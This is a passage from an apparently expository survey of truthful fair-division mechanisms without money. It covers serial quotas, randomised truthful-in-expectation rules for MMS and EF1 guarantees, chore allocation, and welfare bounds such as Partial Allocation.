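Babaioff and colleagues study the general version of this case, where each wanted good is worth between 1 and 1 + ε. If the organiser rounds these values down to 1 and uses their mechanism, a lie can raise a person's value by a factor of at most 1 + ε. But for such values, no fully truthful deterministic rule can both hand out every wanted good and guarantee at least one to anyone who wants n goods, where n is the number of people.

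The prospects improve again if preferences are levelled, meaning that everyone prefers any bundle with more goods to any bundle with fewer. *Fair and Truthful Allocations Under Leveled Valuations* (Christodoulou and Christoforidis, 2024) gives the examples of parties dividing cabinet seats and university departments dividing offices. People may rank bundles of the same size in any way, but no single good can outweigh all the others, so nobody can gain the kind of control over a good that limits truthful rules for general additive valuations.

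A serial-quota rule is then both truthful and EFX. With n people and kn + r goods, where r is less than n, people choose in turn from the goods that remain. The first n − r people each take their favourite k goods, and the others each take k + 1. With eight goods and three people, Ann takes two goods, and then Ben and Carl take three each. Ann may envy Ben, but removing any one of his goods ends the envy, because she could have chosen the other two herself. Ben and Carl prefer any three goods to any two, so neither envies Ann, and removing one good ends any envy between them. The organiser can fix these quotas in advance because she knows everyone wants every good. If people might not want some goods, the right quotas would depend on their reports.

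If the levelled valuations are also additive, everyone gets at least (k − 1)/k of their MMS when k is at least 2. Any way of splitting the goods leaves some bundle with at most k of them, so a person's MMS is the value of a bundle of k goods. Removing the least valuable good from that bundle leaves at least (k − 1)/k of its value, and she prefers any k goods to the k − 1 that remain. Christodoulou and Christoforidis cite a later improvement of this guarantee to k/(k + 1), which is two thirds in the example with eight goods.

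They also prove that, for levelled preferences without ties, these quotas are the only ones possible for a rule that is truthful, EFX, Pareto efficient, neutral and non-bossy. If two quotas differed by two or more, the person with fewer goods would still envy the other after one good was removed from the larger bundle. The people with smaller quotas must also choose first. If Ben took three goods before Ann took two, he could take her favourite pair and one more, and she would still envy him after he gave up the third good.

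## How much fairness does randomisation recover?

Few groups can guarantee in advance that everyone values all wanted goods equally or always prefers more goods to fewer. For general additive valuations, an organiser who cannot use payments can instead randomise part of the allocation.

The way the organiser randomises matters. Suppose Ann and Ben share 20 goods that both value equally. The organiser tosses a coin, the loser picks one good, and the winner gets the other 19. Neither can gain by lying, even after seeing the coin, and each expects the value of ten goods. But one of them always ends up with a single good. Researchers call a lottery over deterministic truthful rules, like this one, universally truthful. Each of its outcomes comes from one of those rules, so their limits still apply, including the cap of 1/⌊m/2⌋ on the guaranteed fraction of the MMS for two people.

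Truthfulness in expectation (TIE) asks for less. For every person i with true valuation v_i, every false report b_i and all reports b_−i of the others,

E[v_i(A_i(v_i, b_−i))] ≥ E[v_i(A_i(b_i, b_−i))].

The average covers only the rule's own random draw. A lie may help an agent in some outcomes, as long as it doesn't help on average, but fairness must hold ex post, in every allocation the draw can produce.

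### Probabilities first, allocations second

Let x_ig be the probability that person i receives good g. With additive valuations, her expected value is the sum of x_ig · v_i(g) over all goods. It depends only on these probabilities, and not on which goods arrive together. The organiser can therefore work in two steps:

1. She chooses a truthful rule for turning reports into probabilities, as if the goods were divisible and x_ig were a fraction.
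2. She finds a lottery over allocations that are all fair and that together give each person each good with the chosen probability.

The second step can use the reports freely, because nothing in it changes anyone's expected value. This would fail for a pair of shoes. A person who receives each shoe with probability 1/2 might get both shoes half the time and neither otherwise, which is worth something to her, or she might always get exactly one, which is worth nothing.

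The simplest approach is to give each person i each good g with equal probability, x_ig = 1/n. These probabilities don't depend on the reports, so the approach is truthful, and nobody feels envy ex ante because everyone has the same chances. *Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) uses equal probabilities to guarantee two people EF1 in every outcome. The organiser needs to split the goods into two bundles so that the allocation is EF1 whoever gets which bundle. She then flips a fair coin to assign them.

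To find such a split, she can list each person's goods from best to worst, group them in pairs down the list, and put the two goods in each pair into different bundles. In the earlier four-good example, Ann ranks the goods a, b, c, d, so her pairs are {a, b} and {c, d}. Ben ranks them b, c, d, a, so his are {b, c} and {d, a}. The bundles {a, c} and {b, d} separate all four pairs. A suitable split always exists because linking the goods in each pair forms loops that alternate between Ann's pairs and Ben's, and she can assign the goods around each loop to the two bundles alternately. EF1 then follows by the same argument as for the later picker in round-robin, with pairs in place of rounds.

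On heads, Ann gets {a, c} and Ben gets {b, d}, worth 14 to each. On tails they get the opposite bundles, worth 10 to each. Both would rather have the heads outcome for certain. But if the organiser skipped the toss whenever the reports showed that both people preferred the same outcome, Ann could gain by lying. If she swapped her reported values for b and c, the split would become {a, b} and {c, d}, and she would get {a, b} for certain, worth 19 to her instead of 14.

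### Where equal chances fall short

With three people, equal chances can rule out EF1. Bu and Tao prove this with the following example.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Carl | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In an EF1 allocation, Ann must get at least one of a, c and d. Otherwise she has at most b, and someone else has two goods she values more than b. With equal chances, she gets one of these three goods on average, so she must get exactly one in every outcome. Likewise, Ben must always get exactly one of b, c and d, and Carl exactly one of a, b and c.

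If Carl gets c instead, he gets neither a nor b. If he also got d, Ann would have at most a and b, worth 3 to her, and would value his bundle at 4 even after removing one good. So Ann or Ben must get d. If Ann gets it, she can't also have a, so Ben gets a. Ben must also get b, the only good left from his three. Carl then holds a good worth 2 to him and values Ben's bundle at 4 after removing one good, so the allocation isn't EF1. The argument is the same if Ben gets d.

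For three people, Bu and Tao therefore let the reports affect the probabilities. They rank the goods by Carl's valuations and group them in threes, and Carl gets each good with probability 1/3. If Ann and Ben have different favourites within a group, each gets their own favourite with probability 2/3 and never gets the other's. If they have the same favourite, all three have an equal chance of getting each good in the group. In every outcome, any envy disappears if we add one good to the envious person's bundle and remove one from the envied person's bundle.

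For n people, Bu and Tao again use equal chances and show that adding (n − 1)² goods and removing n − 1 is enough. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores*, credit them with a later, stronger bound, in which removing a number of goods proportional to √n is enough. Neither bound grows with the number of goods, but for deterministic truthful rules no fixed number is enough, even with two people.

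Randomisation also helps when each good has one of two values. Maximising Nash welfare is not truthful in this case, but Bu and Tao give a randomised rule that is truthful in expectation, EF1 and Pareto efficient. With three possible values, they prove that no truthful rule is both Pareto efficient and envy-free up to any fixed number of goods, even for two people and with randomisation.

Bu and Tao also show that a lottery giving everyone an equal chance of each good can guarantee everyone 1/n of their MMS ex post. No lottery with these probabilities can guarantee more. Suppose Ann values a and b at 3 each and c, d and e at 1 each, while Ben and Carl want only c, d and e, which they value equally. Ann's MMS is 3. She gets a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 1/3, so in some outcome she gets neither. Ben and Carl each need one of c, d and e to get anything they value, so at most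 one is left for Ann, worth a third of her MMS. Nobody else wants a or b, so the organiser could have given Ann a better chance of getting them.

### A share that limits the value of large goods

The guarantees that follow hold for the truncated proportional share (TPS) as well as for the MMS. A person's TPS is the largest number t that satisfies

t = (1/n) × the sum over all goods g of min(v_i(g), t).

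A person's truncated proportional share (TPS) is her proportional share after we cap the value of each good at the TPS. If two people share three goods that one of them values at 10, 1 and 1, her proportional share is 6. She can only reach it by getting the large good. Her TPS is 2, because capping the values at 2 leaves a total of 4, and half of that is 2.

A person's TPS is never below her MMS. If we cap each good's value at her MMS, each bundle in her best n-way split is still worth at least her MMS, so the capped total is at least n times her MMS. The TPS can be higher. If two people share three goods worth 1 each, the MMS is 1 and the TPS is 1.5. One of them gets at most one good, so no rule for two people can guarantee more than two thirds of the TPS, even if everyone is honest.

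Unlike the MMS, the TPS is quick to compute, so a participant can check whether she got the promised fraction.

### Picking in a circle

*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, by Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag, takes its probabilities from a universally truthful rule. The people stand in a fixed circle, and the organiser draws a starting point at random. From there, they follow the serial-quota rule in which each person picks one good, except the last, who gets everything left over. Each person's expected value is at least her proportional share, but the allocations are very unequal. The organiser therefore replaces them with other allocations that keep each person's probability of getting each good the same.

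Suppose that, for a given starting point, each person keeps the first good she picks, but the leftovers no longer all go to the last person. When someone picks in position i, i − 1 goods are already gone. These come from at most i − 1 bundles of her best n-way split, so the remaining goods are worth at least n − i + 1 times her MMS. She then takes the best of the n − i + 1 goods picked from that point on. If she also received a fraction 1/(n − i + 1) of every leftover good, she would have at least her full MMS.

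These fractions add up to more than 1. For three people they are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which sum to 11/6. For n people, the sum is the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows roughly like the natural logarithm of n. Dividing every fraction by H_n brings the sum down to 1 and leaves everyone with at least 1/H_n of their MMS. The organiser then adjusts the fractions so that their average over all starting points matches the original probabilities, and rounds them to whole goods. These two steps lower the guarantee to 1/(H_{n−1} + 2), which is about 21% for ten people.

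The rule needs only each person's ranking of the goods. No rule that relies on rankings alone can guarantee more than 1/H_n of the MMS, even if everyone is honest. For two people this limit is 2/3. To see why, suppose both rank four goods in the order a, b, c, d.

- If one person gets only a, she may value all four goods equally, and then she has half of her MMS.
- In any other allocation, the person without a has at most two of b, c and d. She may value a at 3 and the others at 1 each, and then she has at most two thirds of her MMS.

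With a little more information, Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag reach this limit for two people without losing truthfulness. If Ann and Ben have different favourites, each gets their own for certain. The organiser splits the rest into two bundles that both people consider roughly equal, and tosses a coin. If they have the same favourite, each gets every good with probability 1/2, and the organiser looks for two bundles that are each worth at least two thirds of both people's TPS. She first asks each of them whether the favourite alone is worth that much:

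- If both say yes, it forms one bundle and everything else forms the other.
- If both say no, no single good is very large, so she uses a balanced split as before.
- If only Ann says yes, she takes the goods in threes in the order of Ann's ranking. From each three, the one Ben values most goes into the first bundle, until that bundle is worth between two thirds and four thirds of his TPS. The rest goes into the second bundle.

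In the last case, either bundle is enough for Ann. The first contains the favourite, and the second contains at least two thirds of the value she assigns to the other goods. Ben's values add up to at least twice his TPS, so the second bundle is worth at least two thirds of his TPS to him.

### Why two people cannot get more than two thirds

An organiser who knows two people's values can always give both their full MMS. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* proves that no rule that is truthful in expectation can guarantee both people more than two thirds of their MMS, however much detail they report. The proof uses three valuations, each with an MMS of 3.

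| Valuation | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| V | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a truthful rule always gave both people at least three quarters of their MMS, which is 2.25. Someone who reports U or V then needs a bundle worth 3, because all her values are whole numbers. Someone who reports W needs at least two goods, including a or b.

1. If Ann reports U and Ben reports V, each must get the good they value at 3. Without it, either of them would need the other three goods, and the other person would be left with a good worth 1. Goods c and d add at most 2, so the two people's values add up to at most 8.
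2. If Ann reports W instead, Ben must still get a, or he would take the other three goods and leave her with one. She therefore gets b and at least one of c and d. If her true valuation is U, this is worth at least 4 to her, so she must also expect at least 4 from reporting U. Ben must expect at least 4 for the same reason. Since the total is at most 8, each expects exactly 4.
3. It follows that Ann never gets both c and d when she reports W against Ben's V. If she did, someone with valuation U would average more than 4 by reporting W. So if her true valuation is W and she is honest, she gets 2 + 1 = 3.
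4. If both report V, one person gets only a and the other gets the rest. At least one of them gets only a no more than half the time. If that person's true valuation is W, she expects at least (2.1 + 4)/2 = 3.05 by reporting V, which is more than she gets by being honest.

The argument works for either person, so no such rule exists. Replacing 2.1 with a number closer to 2 rules out every guarantee above two thirds.

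### Nominating goods

For larger groups, Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag conjectured that a rule that uses people's values as well as their rankings could guarantee a constant fraction of the MMS. They came close with a rule that uses each person's ranking and the number of their top n goods they value below a threshold. It guarantees a fraction proportional to 1/log log n, but it is only almost truthful.

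Ma, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, confirmed the conjecture. Their rule guarantees everyone a sixth of their TPS in every outcome, for any number of people and goods. Each person i nominates her n − 1 most valuable goods, which form the set T_i. Her probability of getting good g is

x_ig = 1/n + [g ∈ T_i]/n − (number of others who nominate g)/(n(n − 1)),

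where [g ∈ T_i] is 1 if she nominates g and 0 if she doesn't. Everyone starts with an equal chance, nominating a good raises it, and other people's nominations lower it. For three people, the probabilities are as follows.

| People who nominate the good | Chance for each nominator | Chance for each other person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1/3 |
| One | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Two | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three | 1/3 | – |

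In the earlier example with five goods, only Ann nominates a and b, so she gets each with probability 2/3. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the organiser can make sure Ann always gets at least one of the two goods.

To prove truthfulness, multiply each probability by the good's value and add up. With M as the set of all goods, person i expects

v_i(M)/n + v_i(T_i)/n − (sum of v_i(T_j) over the others j)/(n(n − 1)).

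Her report affects only the middle term. This term is largest when T_i contains the n − 1 goods she truly values most, so reporting truthfully is optimal for her.

Ex-ante envy-freeness follows from comparing two people's probabilities. Everything cancels except their own nominations:

x_ig − x_jg = ([g ∈ T_i] − [g ∈ T_j])/(n − 1).

Person i's expected bundle is therefore worth (v_i(T_i) − v_i(T_j))/(n − 1) more to her than person j's. This difference can't be negative, because no set of n − 1 goods is worth more to her than T_i.

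Suppose Ann values three goods at 10, 6 and 4, and Ben values them at 5, 9 and 6. With two people, each nominates one good. Ann nominates the first and Ben nominates the second, and each gets their nominated good with probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Each gets the third with probability 1/2. Ann's expected value is 10 + 2 = 12, and Ben's is 9 + 3 = 12. Ann values Ben's expected bundle at 6 + 2 = 8, so she doesn't envy him.

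If Ann claimed to like the second good best, both would nominate it. Each good would then go to each person with probability 1/2, so Ann's expected value would be (10 + 6 + 4)/2 = 10. She would no longer be certain of getting the first good. For two people, these probabilities are the same as those from picking in a circle, but for larger groups they differ.

### Compensating the unlucky

The probabilities determine the incentives, but a poorly designed lottery can still produce very unfair allocations. Suppose ten people have the same values. Nine goods are worth 1 each, and many tiny goods are worth 1 in total, so everyone's MMS is 1. Everyone nominates the nine large goods, and all probabilities are 1/10. If the organiser also spreads the tiny goods evenly in every outcome, whoever gets no large good receives only about a tenth of her MMS. The organiser should instead give that person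 all the tiny goods. Each person has a 1/10 chance of missing out on a large good, so everyone still gets each tiny good with probability 1/10.

When people value the goods differently, several of them may need compensation at once and may want the same goods. Ma and colleagues call a good high for a person if it is worth at least a sixth of her TPS, and low otherwise. Their lottery has four stages:

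1. The organiser reserves high goods through a random matching. Each person gets one of her high goods or draws a blank. If her probabilities for high goods add up to at least 1, she never draws a blank.
2. Someone who draws a blank receives a fraction 1/k of each suitable low good. Here k is the smallest whole number that is at least 2 and at least 2n times her probability of drawing a blank. Goods that others have reserved are not suitable, and neither are some that too many people have nominated.
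3. The organiser rounds these fractions to whole goods.
4. She hands out the remaining goods so that everyone's overall probabilities match the formula.

The choice of k keeps the claims on each good within its supply. Each person claims at most half of any good, and the claims on it add up to at most half on average. The matching must also keep people who draw blanks from clustering, so that the actual claims exceed this average by at most half a good. Limiting the total number of blanks isn't enough to prevent clustering. In one example by Ma and colleagues, that number is no higher than expected, but √n people have to share low goods that are worth only one MMS in total to each of them. A further condition limits how many less popular goods the matching can reserve, since it could otherwise take every low good that someone needs as compensation.

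To see why a sixth is achievable, suppose that a of a person's n most valuable goods are low. The definition of the TPS counts each of her n − a high goods as worth at most her TPS, so her low goods must together be worth at least a times her TPS. Ma and colleagues show that k is at most 2a, so a fraction 1/k of all her low goods would be worth at least half her TPS. She loses less than the value of one low good to rounding, and so less than a sixth of her TPS. This would leave her at least a third, and the longest part of their proof shows that the unsuitable goods don't reduce this below a sixth.

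The proof ignores whatever people receive in the last stage, so the rule may guarantee more. Ma and colleagues developed the proof with the help of AI models, which drafted a first version with a guarantee of 1/7. The researchers reworked it to reach 2/13, and GPT-6 Pro then found the improvement to 1/6.

### Comparing the guarantees

The next table gives the fraction of the MMS that each approach guarantees in every outcome. The last column is the upper limit for rules that use only rankings.

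| People | Equal chances | Picking in a circle | Nominating goods | Limit for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 16.7% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 13.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% | 16.7% | 13.4% |

The guarantee of 1/(H_{n−1} + 2) shrinks as n grows, but it stays above the constant 1/6 until n reaches 32. Most families and shared flats would therefore get a stronger guarantee from picking in a circle, or from equal chances if there are three people, than from nominating goods. However, nominating goods ensures that nobody envies anyone ex ante, whereas picking in a circle guarantees only a proportional share in expectation. We can be sure that no rule based on rankings alone matches 1/6 only when there are at least 227 people.

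An organiser who knew people's values could guarantee far more than any of these figures. She could give everyone at least 7/9 of their MMS, and almost all of it in very large groups. Truthfulness must account for some of the difference. *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation* proves that no rule that is truthful in expectation can guarantee more than 6/7 of the MMS for three people, or more than 9/10 for four or more.

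The proof of the second limit starts with n people whose identical values add up to slightly less than 10n, so someone expects less than 10. Under any rule that guarantees more than 9/10 of the MMS, a particular lie would bring her at least 10 in every outcome. For groups of more than three, the best possible guarantee is therefore between the figures in the table and 9/10. The example uses only n + 5 goods, few enough that an allocation giving everyone their full MMS always exists. Allowing small gains from lying doesn't remove the limit. To guarantee the full MMS in this example, a rule would have to let honest people get less than their best lie would bring them, by at least 1/(10n) of that amount, or 1% for ten people.

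### When people dislike risk

Truthfulness in expectation assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average value. Suppose Ann and Ben both value four goods, a, b, c and d, at 10, 9, 4 and 1. The organiser pairs each person's top two goods and bottom two goods, splits the goods into two bundles that separate every pair, and gives each person an equal chance of getting either bundle. Both people have the pairs {a, b} and {c, d}, so two splits are possible. If the organiser's procedure picks {a, c} and {b, d}, Ann gets 14 or 10. If she claims to value c more than b, her pairs become {a, c} and {b, d}, and the only split that separates all the pairs is {a, d} and {b, c}, which gives her 11 or 13. Her average is 12 either way, but if she is cautious she will prefer to lie. Someone who likes risk might lie to make the two outcomes further apart.

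Equal chances also give every report the same expected value, so risk-neutral people gain nothing in expectation by being honest. Their best reason to be honest is that the ex-post guarantee covers only those who report truthfully. Nominating goods gives a stronger incentive, but only to name the right n − 1 goods. The exact values matter only for the lottery.

Risk neutrality is probably a reasonable assumption for colleagues who divide shifts every week, because good and bad luck even out over time. It is less convincing for siblings who divide an inheritance once. The ex-post guarantee limits how badly any of them can do, but it doesn't make honesty optimal for someone who would give up some expected value for more certainty. A universally truthful rule would make honesty optimal for that person too, but it can produce allocations like the one that splits the goods 19 to 1.

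Participants also have to trust the draw. The organiser can help by publishing the whole lottery beforehand. Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag point out that participants can then check their own chances and toss the coins together. The lottery contains at most nm allocations for picking in a circle and at most m(n − 1) + 1 for nominating goods.

### Chores are easier to randomise

For chores, a person's MMS is the lowest cost she can achieve for the worst bundle when she splits the chores herself. A rule is fairer the closer it keeps everyone's cost to this figure. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* shows that, with two people and m chores, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a cost below 2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋ times the MMS. This factor approaches 2 as m grows. Aziz, Li and Wu had a randomised rule for any number of people, but it bounded only the expected cost,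 by a factor that grew with the number of people.

Equal chances work much better for chores than for goods. Lin and colleagues sort each person's chores from most to least costly, divide them into blocks of n, and give each person exactly one chore from each of her blocks. The chore from the first block costs at most her MMS, because some bundle in any split must contain her most costly chore. Each later chore costs no more than the average chore in the block before it, so the later chores together cost at most 1/n of her total, which is at most her MMS. Her bundle therefore costs at most twice her MMS, and a more careful count lowers the factor to 2 − 1/n. Chores are easier because a single bad one can't push someone above her MMS, whereas missing a valuable good could leave her with almost nothing.

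In the worst case, a person gets her most costly chore and a full share of the others. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues let people nominate the chores they most want to avoid. With three people, each nominates one chore. Two people, chosen at random, get only chores they didn't nominate, and the third gets a single leftover chore. Nominating a chore lowers a person's chance of getting it by a fixed amount, so her best choice is to nominate her most costly chore. Nobody's cost exceeds 3/2 of their MMS.

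The factor for nominations rises back towards 2 in larger groups. Lin and colleagues therefore use a different lottery for people who have a few very costly chores. In some draws, such a person is exempt from the costly chores but does more of the small ones. In the others, she does costly chores but fewer small ones. Overall, she gets each chore with probability 1/n. This keeps everyone's cost below 1.97 times their MMS, and a refinement lowers the factor to 15/8. For two people, a separate rule achieves 4/3, which Lin and colleagues prove is the best possible. They also prove that truthful rules can't guarantee a factor below 8/7 for three people, or below 13/12 for any larger number.

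## How much welfare is lost without money, and when can it be regained?

EF1 and the maximin share use only one person's values at a time. Social welfare adds up the values of different people, so it needs a common scale. With payments, people can state their values in dollars. Without payments, doubling all of Ann's values doesn't change what she prefers, so she behaves the same way under any rule, and her behavior can't show whether she cares twice as much as Ben about everything.

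*Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors* (Guo and Conitzer, 2010) scales each person's values to add up to 1. Someone who gets everything is then 100% satisfied, and social welfare is the sum of both people's satisfaction levels. Spliddit's fixed budget of 1,000 points per person has the same effect. This scaling is only a convention, and it treats a person who barely cares about the goods the same as one who badly needs them.

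Even on this scale, a truthful rule can't always give each good to the person who values it most. Suppose Ann values two goods at 0.6 and 0.4, and Ben values them at 0.7 and 0.3. To maximize welfare, the rule would have to give Ben the first good and Ann the second. But Ann could then get the first good, which she values more, by claiming values of 0.8 and 0.2.

Two people can easily secure at least half of the best possible welfare, but guaranteeing more is harder. If they split every good equally, each is 50% satisfied, for a total of 1, and no allocation can give a total above 2.

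### Shopping with play money

Guo and Conitzer's rules allocate divisible goods between two people. For indivisible goods, each person's share becomes their probability of receiving the good, and the rules are truthful in expectation.

A coin toss picks one of two people to be the shopper. The shopper gets one unit of play money to buy shares of the goods, and the other person gets whatever is left. The price of each good rises as she buys more of it, so she buys a whole good only if she values it much more than the other goods. The prices don't depend on anyone's report, so the shopper has no reason to lie, and neither does the other person, whose report has no effect.

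In the version that Guo and Conitzer recommend for two goods, the price of each good rises from 0.31 to 2.31 per unit, and the play money is just enough to buy one whole good. Suppose Ann wants only the first good and Ben values both equally. If Ann shops, she buys all of the first good and Ben gets the second, so welfare is 1.5, the optimum. If Ben shops, he spends half his money on each good and gets about 72% of both. Ann gets the other 28% of the first good, so welfare is 1. The average is 1.25, or 5/6 of the optimum.

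Different prices wouldn't help in this case, because Ben gains exactly what Ann loses whatever share of both goods he buys. So no rule of this kind can guarantee more than 5/6 (about 0.833). The recommended version guarantees 0.828. Guo and Conitzer searched by computer for the best truthful rule when each person can choose from only 51 possible reports, and concluded that no truthful rule for two people can guarantee more than 0.841.

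Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, repeated the calculation with 401 possible reports, which lowered the limit to within a billionth of 5/6, and found a rule that reaches 5/6. Both calculations assume that the rule hands out everything. Cheung shows that a rule that withholds some of the goods can do slightly better than 5/6, but can't guarantee more than 0.8644.

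Shopping works badly when there are many goods. Suppose there are 100 goods, Ben wants only the first, and Ann values it eight times as much as each of the others. The first good accounts for only 7% of her total value, but she spends all her money on it because, even at the lowest price, she could buy only about three other goods instead. Welfare is 0.07 when Ann shops, since Ben gets 99 goods he doesn't want, and 1.93, the optimum, when Ben shops. The average is 1, about 52% of the optimum. Guo and Conitzer prove that the guarantee of every such rule falls to half of the optimum as the number of goods grows, so in the limit these rules guarantee no more than an equal split.

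### Discarding goods instead of charging for them

Garg and Psomas (2022), in *Efficient Mechanisms without Money*, prove that every truthful and Pareto-efficient rule for two people lets one of them take everything she wants, even if the rule can randomise or divide the goods. An equal split is truthful and envy-free and discards nothing, so their suggestion that a truthful rule must discard resources to be at all fair is too strong. An equal split is inefficient, though, because people receive shares of goods they would rather swap. Discarding goods, unlike an equal split, lets the organiser penalise people for what they report.

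Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use this idea to approximate the allocation of divisible goods that maximizes Nash welfare. They call this allocation proportionally fair, because switching to any other allocation changes people's values by percentages that add up to zero or less. For two people, its social welfare is at least 93.3% of the optimum, so this kind of fairness by itself sacrifices little welfare. However, no truthful rule without payments can always produce this allocation.

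Their Partial Allocation mechanism has three steps:

1. The organiser computes the proportionally fair allocation x.
2. For each person i, she computes the proportionally fair allocation of all the goods among the others, as if i were absent.
3. Person i keeps a fraction f_i of every good in her share of x, and the organiser discards the rest.

The fraction is

f_i = (product of the others' values under x) / (product of the others' values without i).

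In the four-good example, Ann values a, b, c and d at 10, 9, 4 and 1, and Ben values them at 1, 10, 9 and 4. If the goods are divisible, the proportionally fair allocation gives Ann all of a and 59% of b, worth 15.35 to her. Ben gets the rest, worth 17.06 to him. Either of them alone would get everything, worth 24. Ann therefore keeps 17.06/24, or 71%, of her share, and Ben keeps 15.35/24, or 64%, of his, which leaves each with a value of 10.9.

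Suppose Ann swaps her reported values for a and b, the lie that worked in round-robin. Her share would be all of a and 70% of b, worth 16.3 to her. But Ben's value would fall to 16, so she would keep only two thirds of her share, worth 10.87 instead of 10.91.

To see why no lie works, multiply Ann's value for her share by the fraction she keeps. The result is

v_Ann(x) × (product of the others' values under x) / (a number that doesn't depend on her report).

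If she is honest, the organiser chooses x to maximise this numerator. Her share shrinks by the factor by which her presence lowers the product of the others' values, so this reduction plays the role of a VCG payment.

### How much each person keeps

Cole and colleagues prove that everyone keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of her proportionally fair value. Suppose Ann leaves and the organiser divides all the goods among the others. Let d_j be the proportional change in person j's value, so that d_j = 0.2 means a gain of 20%. Ann loses 100% of her value. By the definition of proportional fairness, the changes add up to at most zero:

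(sum of d_j over the others) − 1 ≤ 0.

The d_j therefore add up to at most 1. The fraction Ann keeps is one divided by the product of the terms (1 + d_j). For a given sum, this product is largest when all the terms are equal, so each d_j is 1/(n − 1) in the worst case. Hence

f_Ann ≥ (1 + 1/(n − 1))^−(n−1).

This is 1/2 for two people and falls towards 1/e as the group grows. The worst case occurs when everyone shares a single good.

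The next table compares this guarantee with an equal split, which gives everyone 1/n of her total value and therefore at least 1/n of her proportionally fair value. The last column gives (n + 1)/(2n), an upper limit on what any truthful rule can guarantee.

| People | Partial Allocation | Equal split | Limit for truthful rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
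| 10 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 1.0% | 50.5% |

The limit arises because people can hide that they have a favourite. Suppose Ann and Ben share 102 goods. Each values one good at 101 and every other good at 1, and they have different favourites. The proportionally fair allocation gives each person their favourite and half of the other 100 goods, worth 151 in total. If Ann claimed to value all goods equally, the proportionally fair allocation would give Ben only his favourite and Ann the other 101 goods. A rule that guarantees each person a fraction ρ of their proportionally fair value would then have to give Ann about ρ of those goods. Her favourite can't be identified from her claim, so it could be a good she gets at least ρ of, which would make her bundle worth about 201ρ to her. To prevent such lies, the rule must give each person at least that much when both tell the truth.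 They can't both get more than 151, so ρ can be at most about 3/4.

For two people, the mechanism has no better guarantee than an equal split, and in the four-good example an equal split would give each person 12 instead of 10.9. The mechanism does better when tastes differ more. If Ann values two goods at 0.8 and 0.2 and Ben values them at 0.2 and 0.8, each is allocated their favourite good and keeps 80% of it, which is worth 0.64, compared with 0.5 from an equal split.

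This suggests choosing the method based on the reports. *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money*, by Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, seeks such a rule for two people. According to *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019), their MAX mechanism runs Partial Allocation and another rule, then returns whichever outcome has higher social welfare. It guarantees two thirds of the best possible welfare for any number of goods. Cheung raised this fraction to 0.67776 by averaging several versions of Partial Allocation.

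Partial Allocation is envy-free for additive valuations. It also works when people need goods in fixed proportions, such as memory and processors for computing jobs. But siblings would probably object to giving part of an inheritance to strangers. For goods that can't be divided, such as a painting, the fractions become probabilities, and sometimes nobody gets the good.

When many people share a few goods, much less needs to go to waste. Cole and colleagues designed a second mechanism for cases like Czechoslovakia's privatisation in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. Everyone has one unit of play money, and each good has a price p at which demand equals supply. The mechanism guarantees each person a fraction of their proportionally fair value, equal to the smallest value of p/⌈p⌉ across the goods, where ⌈p⌉ is p rounded up to a whole number. If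 every price is above 100, that fraction is more than 99%.

### When values are random

All these guarantees hold even for the worst possible combination of values. In *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, Halpern, Psomas and Zhang assume instead that each person's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. People's values are then on the same scale, and a rule's average welfare is meaningful. The results apply when there are many goods, and "with high probability" means with probability approaching 1 as the number of goods grows.

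With two people, a serial-quota rule can give Ann her favourite 29% of the goods and Ben the rest. Average welfare is then at least (2 + √2)/4, or about 85.4%, of the optimum for any distribution of values, apart from an error that vanishes as the number of goods grows. If values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, for example, Ann values her goods at 0.85 each on average and Ben values his at 0.5. Average welfare is 0.60 per good, compared with 0.67 if each good goes to whoever values it more.

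No truthful rule can guarantee more for every distribution. Suppose each of two people usually values a good at 1 with probability 0.59 and at 0 otherwise, but on rare occasions has a very high value for it. These very high values contribute 0.41 to each person's average value of 1. If each good goes to whoever values it more, the two people's very high values add 0.83 per good and their ordinary values add another 0.83, for a total of 1.66.

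Amanatidis and colleagues proved that every truthful rule for two people that hands out everything combines picking and exchange. If Ann picks, her choice can't depend on Ben's values. At best, she keeps her own jackpots, worth 0.41 per good, and leaves everything else to Ben, who values it at 1 per good on average, for a total of 1.41, or 85.4% of 1.66. Exchange rules can't do better because they move whole bundles instead of giving each jackpot to the person who values it most.

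A quota of 29% may leave Ann envious, especially if all goods have similar values. In such cases, the organiser can let her pick slightly fewer than half the goods. Ann then gets her favourites and Ben gets slightly more goods, so neither envies the other. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang show that for every distribution, at least one of these two quotas makes the allocation envy-free with high probability and still achieves 85.4% of the optimum. The organiser must know enough about the distribution to choose between them.

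### The gambler and the prophet

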